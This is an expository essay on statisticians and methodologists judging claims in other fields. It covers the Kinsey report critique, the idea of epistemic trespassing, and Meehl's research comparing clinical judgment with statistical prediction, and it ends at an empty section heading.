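# Statisticians and Methodologists Correcting Claims in Fields Not Their Own

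## Who are the outside critics, and what do they bring?

Statisticians and other specialists in method often judge claims in sciences they do not practise. Psychology, medicine, brain imaging and machine learning have all had such critics. Some improved the science they criticised, and some were badly wrong. A methodologist here means a specialist in gathering and analysing evidence, whatever the subject. The word covers statisticians, survey researchers and psychometricians, who study how to measure mental qualities such as intelligence.

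### The statisticians and the Kinsey report

In 1948 the zoologist Alfred Kinsey and two colleagues published *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*, a book of tables that became a bestseller. According to its figures, 86% of American men had premarital intercourse by age 30, and 37% had at least one homosexual experience leading to orgasm. Two years later a commission of the American Statistical Association appointed three statisticians to appraise the book's methods. In *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report*, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey (1953) examined the book's interviewing, sampling, analysis and interpretation, and compared it with similar earlier studies.

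The sampling worried the committee most. Kinsey built his tables on 5,300 interviews with volunteers. According to the statistician Brian Everitt's *History of Surveys of Sexual Behavior*, Kinsey's team recruited through clubs and institutions, public appeals and referrals from other subjects, and occasionally paid people. Kinsey knew about random sampling, but he did not think that Americans picked at random would answer questions about sex truthfully. The committee concluded that his results were "subject to systematic errors of unknown magnitude due to selective sampling". *Extracting Valid Sexological Findings from Severely Flawed and Biased Population Samples* (Brecher and Brecher, 1986) quotes this conclusion in order to attack it.

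The committee also conceded a good deal. Two 1955 reviews, both excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of William Gemmell Cochran's books*, describe the full version of the critique. In one appendix, the psychologist W. O. Jenkins compared Kinsey's work with the eight other most important sex studies and judged it the best of them, though far from perfect. Another appendix, 110 pages long, assessed six leading reviews of Kinsey's book. The three statisticians largely agreed with those reviewers, so they were partly judging a dispute that had already begun.

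The statisticians who visited Kinsey in Indiana gave him modest advice. They said he should have marked which of his statements had no documentation behind them and been slower to draw precise conclusions from a limited sample. They also urged smaller samples, but he refused. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Funding a Sexual Revolution* traces his refusal to his earlier career, when he studied wasps by the hundred thousand, and to his belief that more subjects always meant better conclusions. But people, unlike wasps, can decline to take part. Kinsey did change his approach somewhat. When the volume on women came out in 1953, *Time* noted that he no longer tried to apply his findings to the whole country.

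*Sources of Sampling Bias in Sex Studies*, published soon afterwards in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, tested whether volunteering had distorted the numbers. It used data on engaged, college-educated couples, some of whom had volunteered for a Kinsey-style interview while others had refused to talk about sex until after the wedding. Once they had married, everyone still in the study answered the same questions. Volunteers and refusers differed significantly on one item out of seven. Eleven further comparisons found no link between joining organisations and sexual behaviour. These results give Kinsey some support, but the study included only 159 couples who had refused, so it could have missed a gap of several percentage points, and educated engaged couples do not represent the whole country. Everitt cites later studies in which people who volunteer for sex surveys are more sexually experienced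 than people who decline. When the National Opinion Research Center ran a representative national survey some four decades after Kinsey, it found generally more conservative behaviour, as Burroway (2008) recounts in *According To The Kinsey Reports*. Behaviour may have changed in the meantime, so that survey cannot establish the size of Kinsey's error either, and "unknown magnitude" is still an accurate description.

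### Why the trade claims to travel

None of the three statisticians specialised in sex research, which few people at the time would have found odd. Cochran had analysed fifty years of fertiliser experiments at an English research station and later sat on the US Surgeon General's committee on smoking and health. Mosteller worked on the failed election polls of 1948, the safety of the anaesthetic halothane, school inequality, weather modification and the disputed authorship of the *Federalist* papers. Tukey earned two degrees in chemistry and a doctorate in topology, then learned statistics during the war, largely over meals with a colleague. *Quiet Contributor* (Anscombe, 2003) quotes him as saying that he taught the first statistics course he was ever in.

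Outside critics can work across fields because the same mistakes occur wherever people sample, test or fit models. Relying on volunteers, for example, causes the same problem in a study of sex lives as in a study of diets. Methods also move between fields. In a 1955 review excerpted by MacTutor, the sociologist Frederick Stephan observed that most modern survey sampling had come to sociology from elsewhere, particularly agricultural research. Fienberg, Hoaglin and Tanur (2013), in *Frederick Mosteller*, quote an observer who guessed that Mosteller and Tukey had served on or assisted more technical committees than anybody else alive. The observer thought committees wanted them for their judgment about how to frame an inquiry and what the evidence would support, as well as for their skill with numbers.

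Statisticians themselves have described limits to what an outsider can bring. In the first half of *Errors*, an encyclopedia article by Mosteller and Elashoff, Mosteller warned that each subject, indeed each study, is likely to have difficulties that nobody has yet catalogued. He thought that people who work in a field for a few years learn many of these but mostly never write them down. The survey statistician W. Edwards Deming was blunter about sampling frames, the lists from which surveys draw their samples. He wrote in *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) that whether a frame is good enough is a matter for "substantive judgment and not knowledge of statistical theory". His example is a survey of typewriters in business whose frame leaves out small firms. Somebody has to know whether small firms matter to the typewriter trade.

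### The basic concepts

**Sampling error** is the error that comes from looking at only some members of a population. If Kinsey's 5,300 men had been a random sample, the standard error of his 37% would be √(0.37 × 0.63 / 5,300), or about 0.7 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a **95% confidence interval** of 35.7% to 38.3%. The 95% means that if researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure. With only 100 men, the interval would extend about 9.5 points either way.

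The calculation requires a sample in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection. Langer Research Associates, a polling firm, still quotes a 1945 statement of that rule. Volunteer samples don't meet it, and the resulting error is called **selection bias**. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men have had some experience that a survey asks about. If 60% of those 200 volunteer but only 30% of the other 800 do, the researcher interviews 120 men with the experience and 240 without it, and reports 33% when the true figure is 20%. With a thousand times as many men, the result would still be 33%, but with a tiny and misleading confidence interval. Two of Kinsey's successors at his institute, whom Burroway quotes, recalled his conviction that biases would average out as the sample grew and became more varied.

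Leonard (2016), in *John W. Tukey and the Kinsey Reports on Human Sexuality*, repeats a story in which Tukey told Kinsey that three people picked at random would have been better than 300 of Kinsey's choosing. That is probably wrong. If the true figure is near 37%, an estimate from three random men would typically miss by about 28 points, so Kinsey's selection would have to be biased by about that much before the three did better.

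Brecher and Brecher make a more serious defence of Kinsey. Edward Brecher had run a large sex survey himself, and he accepted that volunteers cannot be used to estimate what proportion of men do something. But he argued that much of science looks for links between things, such as Kinsey's finding that men who reached puberty late had less sex in later life. For that purpose, he thought, it does no harm to compare two groups of volunteers, provided both volunteered under the same conditions. His argument depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose that age at puberty and later sexual activity are unrelated, and that there are 100 men in each combination of early or late puberty and active or inactive later life. Forty men volunteer from each group except the late and inactive, of whom only ten volunteer because they are embarrassed. Among the volunteers, 80% of the late developers are active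 against 50% of the early ones, though there is no such link among all 400 men. Brecher was right that a link can survive a poor sample, and that checking it in very different groups helps, but a link found among volunteers does still need that check.

A **p-value** is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, p = 0.04, because a fair coin splits 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time. By a common convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the coin is fair. If it came from an ordinary wallet, it is almost certainly fair despite the result.

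**Multiple comparisons** are many such tests run at once, so that some succeed by chance. The study of engaged couples made eighteen comparisons, seven on volunteering and eleven on organisations. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The study found exactly one. If a researcher had reported only that result and left out the other seventeen, it would have looked like a real finding.

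**Confounding** occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared, or is unevenly spread between them, and so produces or hides a difference. Suppose hospital A treats 900 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and 90 of the severe patients and 1 of the mild die. Hospital B treats 100 severe cases and 900 mild ones, and 12 of the severe patients and 18 of the mild die. A's overall death rate is 9.1% and B's is 3%, yet A does better with both severe patients (10% against 12%) and mild ones (1% against 2%). Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but thinking to ask about severity takes some familiarity with hospitals. The criticism is therefore partly domain-dependent, rather than purely content-neutral, meaning that its force does not depend on facts about the subject.

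**Overfitting** happens when a model matches the accidents of the data used to build it. If someone writes down 1,000 random strings of ten heads and tails and then tosses a coin ten times, on average about one of the strings will match every toss. That match has no predictive power, so a rule found this way will get only about five of the next ten tosses right. Those next ten tosses are **held-out data**, which the modeller keeps back from the fitting and uses only for the test. A model with thousands of adjustable settings in effect searches through far more than 1,000 strings, so an outsider can learn very little from its score on the data used to build it.

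### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason for a belief. Someone sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. If a friend says that a red lamp is shining on the wall, its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is red, though it may still be. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. If the friend instead says that they painted the wall white yesterday, that is a reason to think the belief is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater.

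The Kinsey committee undercut Kinsey's claim but did not rebut it. It argued that 5,300 volunteers could not support a figure like 37% for American men, and left open whether the true figure was higher, lower or much the same. Leonard, going over the affair decades later, thinks Kinsey's main conclusions could well be broadly true even though the exact numbers should not be trusted, and nothing in the committee's argument contradicts him. A rebuttal would have claimed that the true figure was, say, 15%. To support that, the committee would have had to do sex research itself, with a better sample, men willing to be interviewed and some idea of when they were lying.

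An undercutting critic, who argues only that a study hasn't shown its claim to be true, has less to prove than a critic who argues that the claim is false. They can often make their case from the original researchers' own description of what they did. But critics can easily slip from the first argument to the second, and sometimes do, even though the second also needs evidence about the subject.

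### How far outside?

Critics also differ in how far outside a field they are. Mosteller was an outsider to sex research but fairly familiar with the study of human behaviour. He had held a post in Harvard's Department of Social Relations since 1946, and Fienberg and colleagues credit the book on learning he co-wrote with Robert Bush with opening up mathematical psychology as a research area. By 1957 he was president of the Psychometric Society.

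Several of the best-known critics had close ties to the fields they criticised. Paul Meehl, who argued that simple formulas predict patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians do, was a clinical psychologist who saw patients. John Ioannidis, famous for arguing that most published research findings are false, trained as a physician.

Kinsey was also accused of being an outsider. Psychiatrists complained that a man who had spent his career studying insects lacked the background to study human sexuality. One of them, Lawrence Kubie, wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1948 that Kinsey did not understand sex deeply enough even to know which questions to ask. Kubie was accusing him of what philosophers now call epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgment on questions in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills. By 1948 Kinsey had been collecting sexual histories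 for a decade, and by the committee's own comparison he had done it better than anyone before him.

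## When is it a fault for an expert to judge another field?

When Kubie attacked Kinsey's credentials, he assumed that only some backgrounds equip a person to judge a question. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne tried to explain what a person needs to judge a question and what is wrong with judging without it. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, who came to believe that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Studies by medical researchers found no such effects. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

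Pauling is an easy case because he was wrong about a plainly medical question. A methodologist's position is usually less clear. Suppose a company randomly assigns 500 heart patients to a new drug and 500 to a placebo. A hundred of the patients on the drug stop taking it, and the company leaves them out of its analysis but keeps everyone in the placebo group. Within a year, 40 of the 400 patients still on the drug (10%) go into hospital, against 75 of the 500 on the placebo (15%). A statistician who has never studied the heart makes an undercutting criticism: the analysis is invalid because patients who stop taking a drug may be sicker than those who continue. She then makes a rebutting claim, that the drug does not work.

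### Evidence, skills and hybridized questions

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in it has enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were mistaken. People who stray into another field may lack its evidence, its skills or both. The statistician probably has the skills to read a trial, but she lacks most of the evidence about the drug, such as what it does in the body, how earlier trials turned out and why patients tend to stop taking it.

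Many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. For instance, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. A question can also become hybridized over time. Philosophers between the 1950s and the 1980s approached free will through conceptual analysis and thought experiments, but neuroscientists and psychologists have since produced evidence that bears on it. On this account, a philosopher who still uses only the older methods can become a trespasser while working on the same question as before.

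Whether the heart drug works is also a hybridized question, so a cardiologist can trespass as well as a statistician. A cardiologist who answers from the drug's chemistry and ignores how the company dropped its patients has also used only half of what the question needs.

Ballantyne sees two honest ways for an expert to avoid this fault. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. The other is to answer only a narrower question that belongs to one's own field, or to make a conditional claim. Without knowing any cardiology, the statistician could say that *if* the patients who stopped were sicker than the rest, the company's comparison makes the drug look better than it is. But Ballantyne warns that narrower questions often turn out to be hybridized as well.

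He objects to experts giving confident answers outside their field, but not to their investigating questions there. He argues that experts who realise they have answered a question without the evidence or skills it needs have a reason to be less confident. That reason concerns how they formed the belief and is not direct evidence about whether it is true. He contrasts them with a mechanic who runs a quick, reliable test on an engine and skips a longer one, which is fine because the quick test is good enough. Trespassers who know that the question is hybridized have reason to doubt that their own field's resources are enough. He leaves open how much confidence they should lose.

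In the drug case, simple arithmetic alone counts against the second statement. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients who stopped were admitted to hospital. Including all 100 in the analysis gives 70 admitted out of 500, or 14%, against 15% on the dummy pill. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.4 points in favour of the dummy pill to 5.4 points in favour of the drug. At the end most favourable to the drug, it would prevent more than a third of admissions. The statistician has shown that the trial is uninformative, and she should know from her own training not to call the drug useless.

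Ballantyne's account matters more if the trial is bigger. With 50,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would extend less than half a percentage point either way, and the drug's benefit would look small at best. Even then, it would take a cardiologist to judge whether the company chose a sensible dose, whether these were the patients most likely to benefit, and whether a year was long enough.

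### What a trespasser might say in defence

A trespasser may reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology for this reason and thinks he is entitled to, but he adds that researchers are often too quick to write off work they don't do themselves, and that it is hard to recognise a worthless field from outside. The defence suits methodologists better than he suggests, because they often object that a field's evidence is bad. If every earlier trial of the heart drug dropped patients in the same way, the cardiologist's extra evidence is much weaker. But the statistician would have to read those trials to know that, and by then she would have learned some of the field.

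Another defence is that one's own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne doubts that this happens often, because it would be odd for a debate to continue if somebody had conclusive evidence. This objection is weaker against a methodologist than against most people, since a debate can easily continue after a decisive statistical argument if few participants can follow the statistics. Still, the defence covers only what the argument proves, which in the drug case is the first statement.

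Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills transfer. This is a natural defence for methodologists, whose skills are meant for use on many subjects. But skills may not transfer even if the rules of inference are the same in every field, because people can still misapply those rules in an unfamiliar one.

Ballantyne looks for an answer in a century of psychological research on transfer. In a 1941 experiment, which repeated one from 1908, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at a target under water. Some had first heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes a submerged object appear to be where it isn't. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others, because the principle they had learned still applied.

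Other attempts at transfer fail. In one study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine could not solve one about warfare that had the same structure. Brazilian children who did sums correctly when selling corn and peanuts in the street got similar sums wrong on paper. Skills can also transfer when they should not, which psychologists call overzealous transfer. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he "only had to add".

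A study of historians offers perhaps the closest parallel to a methodologist working in another field. Samuel Wineburg, an educational psychologist, gave professional historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects did better than the students because they examined who had written each document and why. This suggests that a general skill helps in an unfamiliar subject, though less than the same skill combined with knowledge of that subject. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) write in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that the further people go from their own field, the less likely they are to transfer their skills successfully.

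Ballantyne uses this research to raise two objections to the defence. First, trespassers have no track record in the new field, and a good record in their own is a poor substitute when small changes of setting can stop skills from transferring. He compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it. Second, they lack background knowledge, and without it advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is hard to follow. The statistician knows to ask why patients stopped taking the drug, but a cardiologist could tell her whether this kind of drug often makes people dizzy in the first week.

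The second objection is stronger. Much of the research on transfer concerns children and puzzles, and it may not apply well to people who change subjects for a living. Cochran went from fertiliser trials to sex surveys to smoking. He had no track record in sex research, but unlike the pianist, he had one in entering new fields. Even so, Ballantyne points out that transferred skills meet only half of his definition of expertise. A statistician whose skills transfer perfectly still lacks the cardiologist's evidence, so this defence doesn't justify her claim that the drug does not work.

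### Authority and the people who rely on it

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise that they are trespassing, but he predicts that many never will, because people who know little about a subject tend not to know how little they know. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) wants an account that also covers experts who don't realise they are trespassing, and in which their expertise matters, since anybody can hold a badly supported opinion. DiPaolo argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects novices' vulnerability to that authority.

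On DiPaolo's account, whether the statistician is at fault depends on her audience. If she tells a cardiologist over coffee that the drug is useless, the cardiologist can correct her. If she says it on television, a patient may stop taking the drug. Viewers have just heard her correctly explain what is wrong with the company's analysis. They can tell that she knows far more about trials than they do, but not that she knows less about hearts than a cardiologist. Her sound criticism of the analysis makes her claim about the drug more credible, so a methodologist who oversteps is harder to detect than a chemist who recommends vitamins. DiPaolo's account is less helpful than Ballantyne's on what she should believe in private, where there is no novice to mislead.

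Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, under which experts speaking outside their field should qualify what they say whenever listeners might take it for expert testimony. Satta argues that a disclaimer is not enough for an expert witness in court, who should avoid trespassing altogether. He also thinks that judges and jurors can often spot a trespasser from credentials and track record. That works for a chemist talking about vitamins, but it would probably fail for the statistician, because they would see the same credentials for both of her statements, though those credentials qualify her to make only the first.

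### Neighbours and useful intruders

Fields are also less separate than Ballantyne's picture of fences and guard dogs implies. They overlap, and some sit inside others, so training in one gives a person some authority in the next. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the haematologist in charge of the patient refuses because the patient cannot absorb enough food to survive it. The haematologist has overruled a specialist on a cancer treatment and has done nothing suspect. The authority extends only as far as the overlap. A hospital lawyer who helped write the hospital's policy on the legal criteria for brain death can speak with confidence about those criteria, but not about how to set a ventilator.

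This fits the statistician's first statement well, because trial analysis belongs to both medicine and statistics, and she would not be an outsider there. Her second statement lies partly outside the overlap between the two fields. But someone has to know where that overlap ends, and a person who knows only one of the fields is badly placed to see it.

People also disagree about which field a question belongs to. Ballantyne reports that philosophers of religion regard the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser. Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists, and adds that many scholars of religious studies apparently see the philosophers as the trespassers. The statistician could likewise say that the company's doctors trespassed first, when they analysed a trial without knowing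 how.

*How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* suggests that trespassing by experts from other fields affects Canadian guidelines on breast screening. Kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018, and the teams behind it included no breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist. The worry is reasonable, because a kidney specialist can read a trial report but may not notice that the mammograms in the trial were poor. But specialists who work in screening have an interest in its success. A panel's membership shows what it might miss, but critics still have to find the mistake in the guideline.

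Pavličić, Dimitrijević and colleagues (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, take a more charitable view of trespassing. They argue that some important discoveries would not have happened without it, that people labelled as trespassers can be trustworthy sources, and that whole interdisciplinary fields depend on experts from elsewhere. The discoveries show that banning trespassing would do harm. But they are poor evidence that a given trespasser is likely to be right, because people tend to remember the outsiders who succeeded, a selection bias like the one in Kinsey's sample.

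One collection of cases includes failures as well as successes. The drug company Eli Lilly started a business, InnoCentive, that posted online 21 problems Lilly's chemists could not solve. Outsiders, including a patent lawyer, solved just over a third of them. That is an impressive share of the problems, but many suggestions may have failed for each one that worked. The company could also test a proposed solution before relying on it. On this view, the statistician may guess that the drug is useless, provided that somebody runs another trial before patients act on her guess.

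### Telling from the inside

None of these accounts gives the statistician a way to check, while she is working, whether her skill has transferred. Suppose she next reads an antibiotic trial that also left out patients after assigning them to treatment, and she objects as before. Doctors treating a serious infection often can't wait the days a laboratory may need to grow bacteria from a sample, so the patients in this trial were assigned to treatment before their results were known. The researchers took a sample from everyone before treatment began, and later left out the patients in both groups whose samples turned out to contain no bacteria. The drug could not have influenced who was dropped, so the comparison is still fair. Her objection to the heart trial was sound because the drug in that trial could have influenced who was dropped. Unless she knows how the laboratory works, the two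 cases may look the same to her, and she will feel equally sure about both.

Ballantyne says that experts can expect their skills to transfer if they know that the new field shares the "deep structure" of their own. The statistician lacks that knowledge. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they almost always lack a feel for when to defer and to whom, which comes from long experience in a field. Someone with that feel might have hesitated over the antibiotic trial and asked a microbiologist.

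Ballantyne, too, recommends asking. He suggests that trespassers work with a colleague from the other field, who can check whether their answer sounds right. This would have caught the mistake about the antibiotic. It is less useful to a methodologist who believes that the whole field analyses its data badly, since a colleague trained in that field may consider the bad analysis normal. If the colleague objects, the methodologist has to decide whether she has misunderstood the subject or the colleague has misunderstood the statistics, and her confidence in her own skill doesn't help her decide.

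## Can a formula predict better than the experienced clinician?

When a methodologist and a practitioner disagree, they can sometimes settle the matter by both making predictions and counting who is right more often. Researchers have run such contests since the 1920s. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early ones in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and concluded that experienced clinicians hardly ever predict people's behavior better than a simple formula does.

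Many clinicians reacted angrily, but they could not dismiss Meehl as an outsider because he was a clinician too. He listed himself in the Yellow Pages, according to his *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (1973).

### Collecting facts and combining them

Meehl distinguished the facts about a person from the method of combining them into a prediction. The facts can be anything from a test score to a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Clinicians combine them in their heads, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. The alternative is a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table of past results, which always turns the same facts into the same prediction. Meehl compared only these two methods. He had no objection to clinical impressions as such, and a formula can include them.

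Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 30-item scale from 1941 for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were psychiatrists' judgments, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense. The hospital's psychiatrists also made predictions. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists did so for about 52%. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Psychiatrists used facts like these every day, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined them.

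The sociologist Ernest Burgess made the first known comparison of a formula with clinical judgment in 1928, using men on parole in Illinois. He scored each man by counting how many of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, applied to him. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men who scored 16 or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five. Two prison psychiatrists also sorted the men. When they expected a man to violate parole, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. Burgess's tally was also right 51% of the time, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left some cases undecided.

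By 1954 about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. In several of them the clinicians had extra information. College counsellors predicting first-year grades, for example, had interviewed each student and read an eight-page form about hobbies, siblings and study habits. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Meehl originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but its authors had inflated their test statistics, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. By their count, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

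### The tally since 1954

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour, and found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. The topics ranged from psychiatric diagnosis and parole to bankruptcies and football games. They left out studies in which clinicians and formulas judged different people, and some in which only the clinicians could pass on hard cases, because one side might have had easier cases. But they kept studies in which the clinicians had more information than the formula. Most of the studies were of this kind, and none gave the formula more information.

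They took the median difference in each study as its result and counted a win only when it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won eight, and 64 were roughly level. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' eight wins had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. With so many ties, the review is better evidence that clinicians seldom win than that they usually lose. A tie can still favour the formula, which generally costs less. Recht reports a similar split in a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinicians and the rest were about even.

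Doctors do better when they are diagnosing patients in front of them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons between doctors and statistical rules, across 13 conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. Doctors and rules missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons, though the rule raised fewer false alarms in nine of those. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight others. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors.

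Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors and scoring rules come from the cut-off each uses to call a patient ill. In one study of 607 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung, doctors caught 54% of the clots and correctly cleared 76% of the patients without one. A scoring rule with a low cut-off caught 79% and cleared 57%. With a higher cut-off, the same rule caught 59% and cleared 78%, almost the same as the doctors.

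The doctors may also have had better data. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) discuss a study in which an intensive-care doctor predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The doctor had examined the patients and might have seen things the system's inputs left out. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed such judgments.

### Why the formula is so hard to beat

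Recht attributes Meehl's result to the conditions of the contest. There are only a few possible outcomes, such as reoffending or not. Both sides have the same facts, recorded in machine-readable form, and are judged by how well they do on average.

Suppose a parole board knows only whether each of 200 men had a steady job before prison. Of the 100 who had one, 20 will reoffend, and of the 100 who did not, 60 will. A rule based on these rates predicts that no one in the first group will reoffend and that everyone in the second will. It is right about 80 men in the first group and 60 in the second, or 140 out of 200.

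A psychiatrist who also knows only whether each man is employed tries to do better than the rule. He follows it for most of the men but makes ten exceptions in each group. Nothing he knows distinguishes one employed man from another, so his exceptions are no better than random picks. On average, only two of the ten employed men he picks will reoffend, so he gets two right where the rule would have got eight. In the other group he gets four of his ten right, against six for the rule. He averages 132 correct predictions in total. Any other set of exceptions would also lower his average, so he can match the rule only by making no exceptions.

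Probabilities work the same way. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the man reoffends and 0 if he doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a share *q* of a group reoffends and every man in it gets the forecast *p*, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, 20% for the employed men and 60% for the others. Once people agree on how to score predictions, the scoring rule determines the best way to make them, which Recht calls "metrical determinism."

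He also calls the contest rigged and says that statistical rules win almost by definition, which goes a little too far. The arithmetic shows that the best possible rule cannot predict worse than a judge with the same facts, provided that the rates stay the same. Burgess's tally was not the best possible rule, and most of the clinicians in Grove's review had more facts than the formula used. Clinicians could therefore have won, and researchers had to run the contests to find out that they rarely did.

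Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' judgments of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic and fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. The equation copied the weight the clinician gave each piece of evidence, mistakes included, but applied it the same way every time. Each of the 29 equations agreed with the actual diagnoses more often than the clinician it was based on.

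### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised one of the best objections to relying on a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but somebody then learns that he is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anyone would ignore the equation. Clinicians argue that their patients have "broken legs" too, meaning rare but decisive facts that no formula includes.

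Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and formulas score the same whenever they agree. If clinicians were usually right when they overrode the formula, they would predict better overall, but they don't. A hip cast is also an unusually good reason for an override, because it is easy to see and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole officer's sense that a man has changed is much less reliable.

They admit that this reply has a gap, because clinicians also depart from the formula through inconsistency, and those mistakes can hide some good overrides. Suppose the psychiatrist in the parole example learns that ten of the employed men are drinking heavily, and that eight of those ten will reoffend. If he makes exceptions only for them, he gets 146 right and beats the rule. If he also makes ten random exceptions among the other employed men and ten among the unemployed, he gets about 137 right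 and does worse than the rule, even though he has useful information that it lacks.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) also argues, in general terms, that experts can hold information no algorithm could capture and still predict worse than an algorithm, so comparing overall accuracy can't show whether they have anything to add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, suggest checking whether experts can tell apart cases that look identical to the algorithm. They found that although the algorithms often did better on average, human judgment could improve predictions for some cases that could be identified in advance.

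Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separately examined cases where experts deliberately overrode a formula. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang have since studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when setting bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

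Knowing how accurate a rule is does not stop people from overriding it. In an experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, researchers asked participants to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them about a rule that is right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups would have done better by always following the rule.

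### Better clinicians and unique patients

Clinicians also objected that the studies had tested mediocre clinicians. But in Grove's review, experience and training made little difference to how well clinicians did compared with the formula. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgments was right, and they were still much less accurate than a simple equation with four variables. Grove and Meehl say that the best clinicians in a study typically about match the formula, and ask why any clinicians should assume they are among the best without having kept a record. The bail study makes this objection stronger than it was in 1996, because one judge in ten beat the algorithm. But identifying those judges requires a record of past decisions, which is what Grove and Meehl were asking for.

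Other critics said that group statistics do not apply to an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, and full knowledge of his life would show which. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once. He can choose between two six-shot revolvers, one with one bullet and one with five. He will either live or die, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had pointed out in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

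A harder problem behind Allport's objection is that everyone belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl used Meehl himself, then 75, as the example. His estimated chance of dying within a year started at the figure for white men his age, rose if they added his damaged heart valve, and fell if they added his daily five-mile walk. Adding details makes the group more like the person but leaves fewer people to count. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups. The formula can't determine which facts are worth including, so somebody has to decide.

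### Choosing the outcome and the facts

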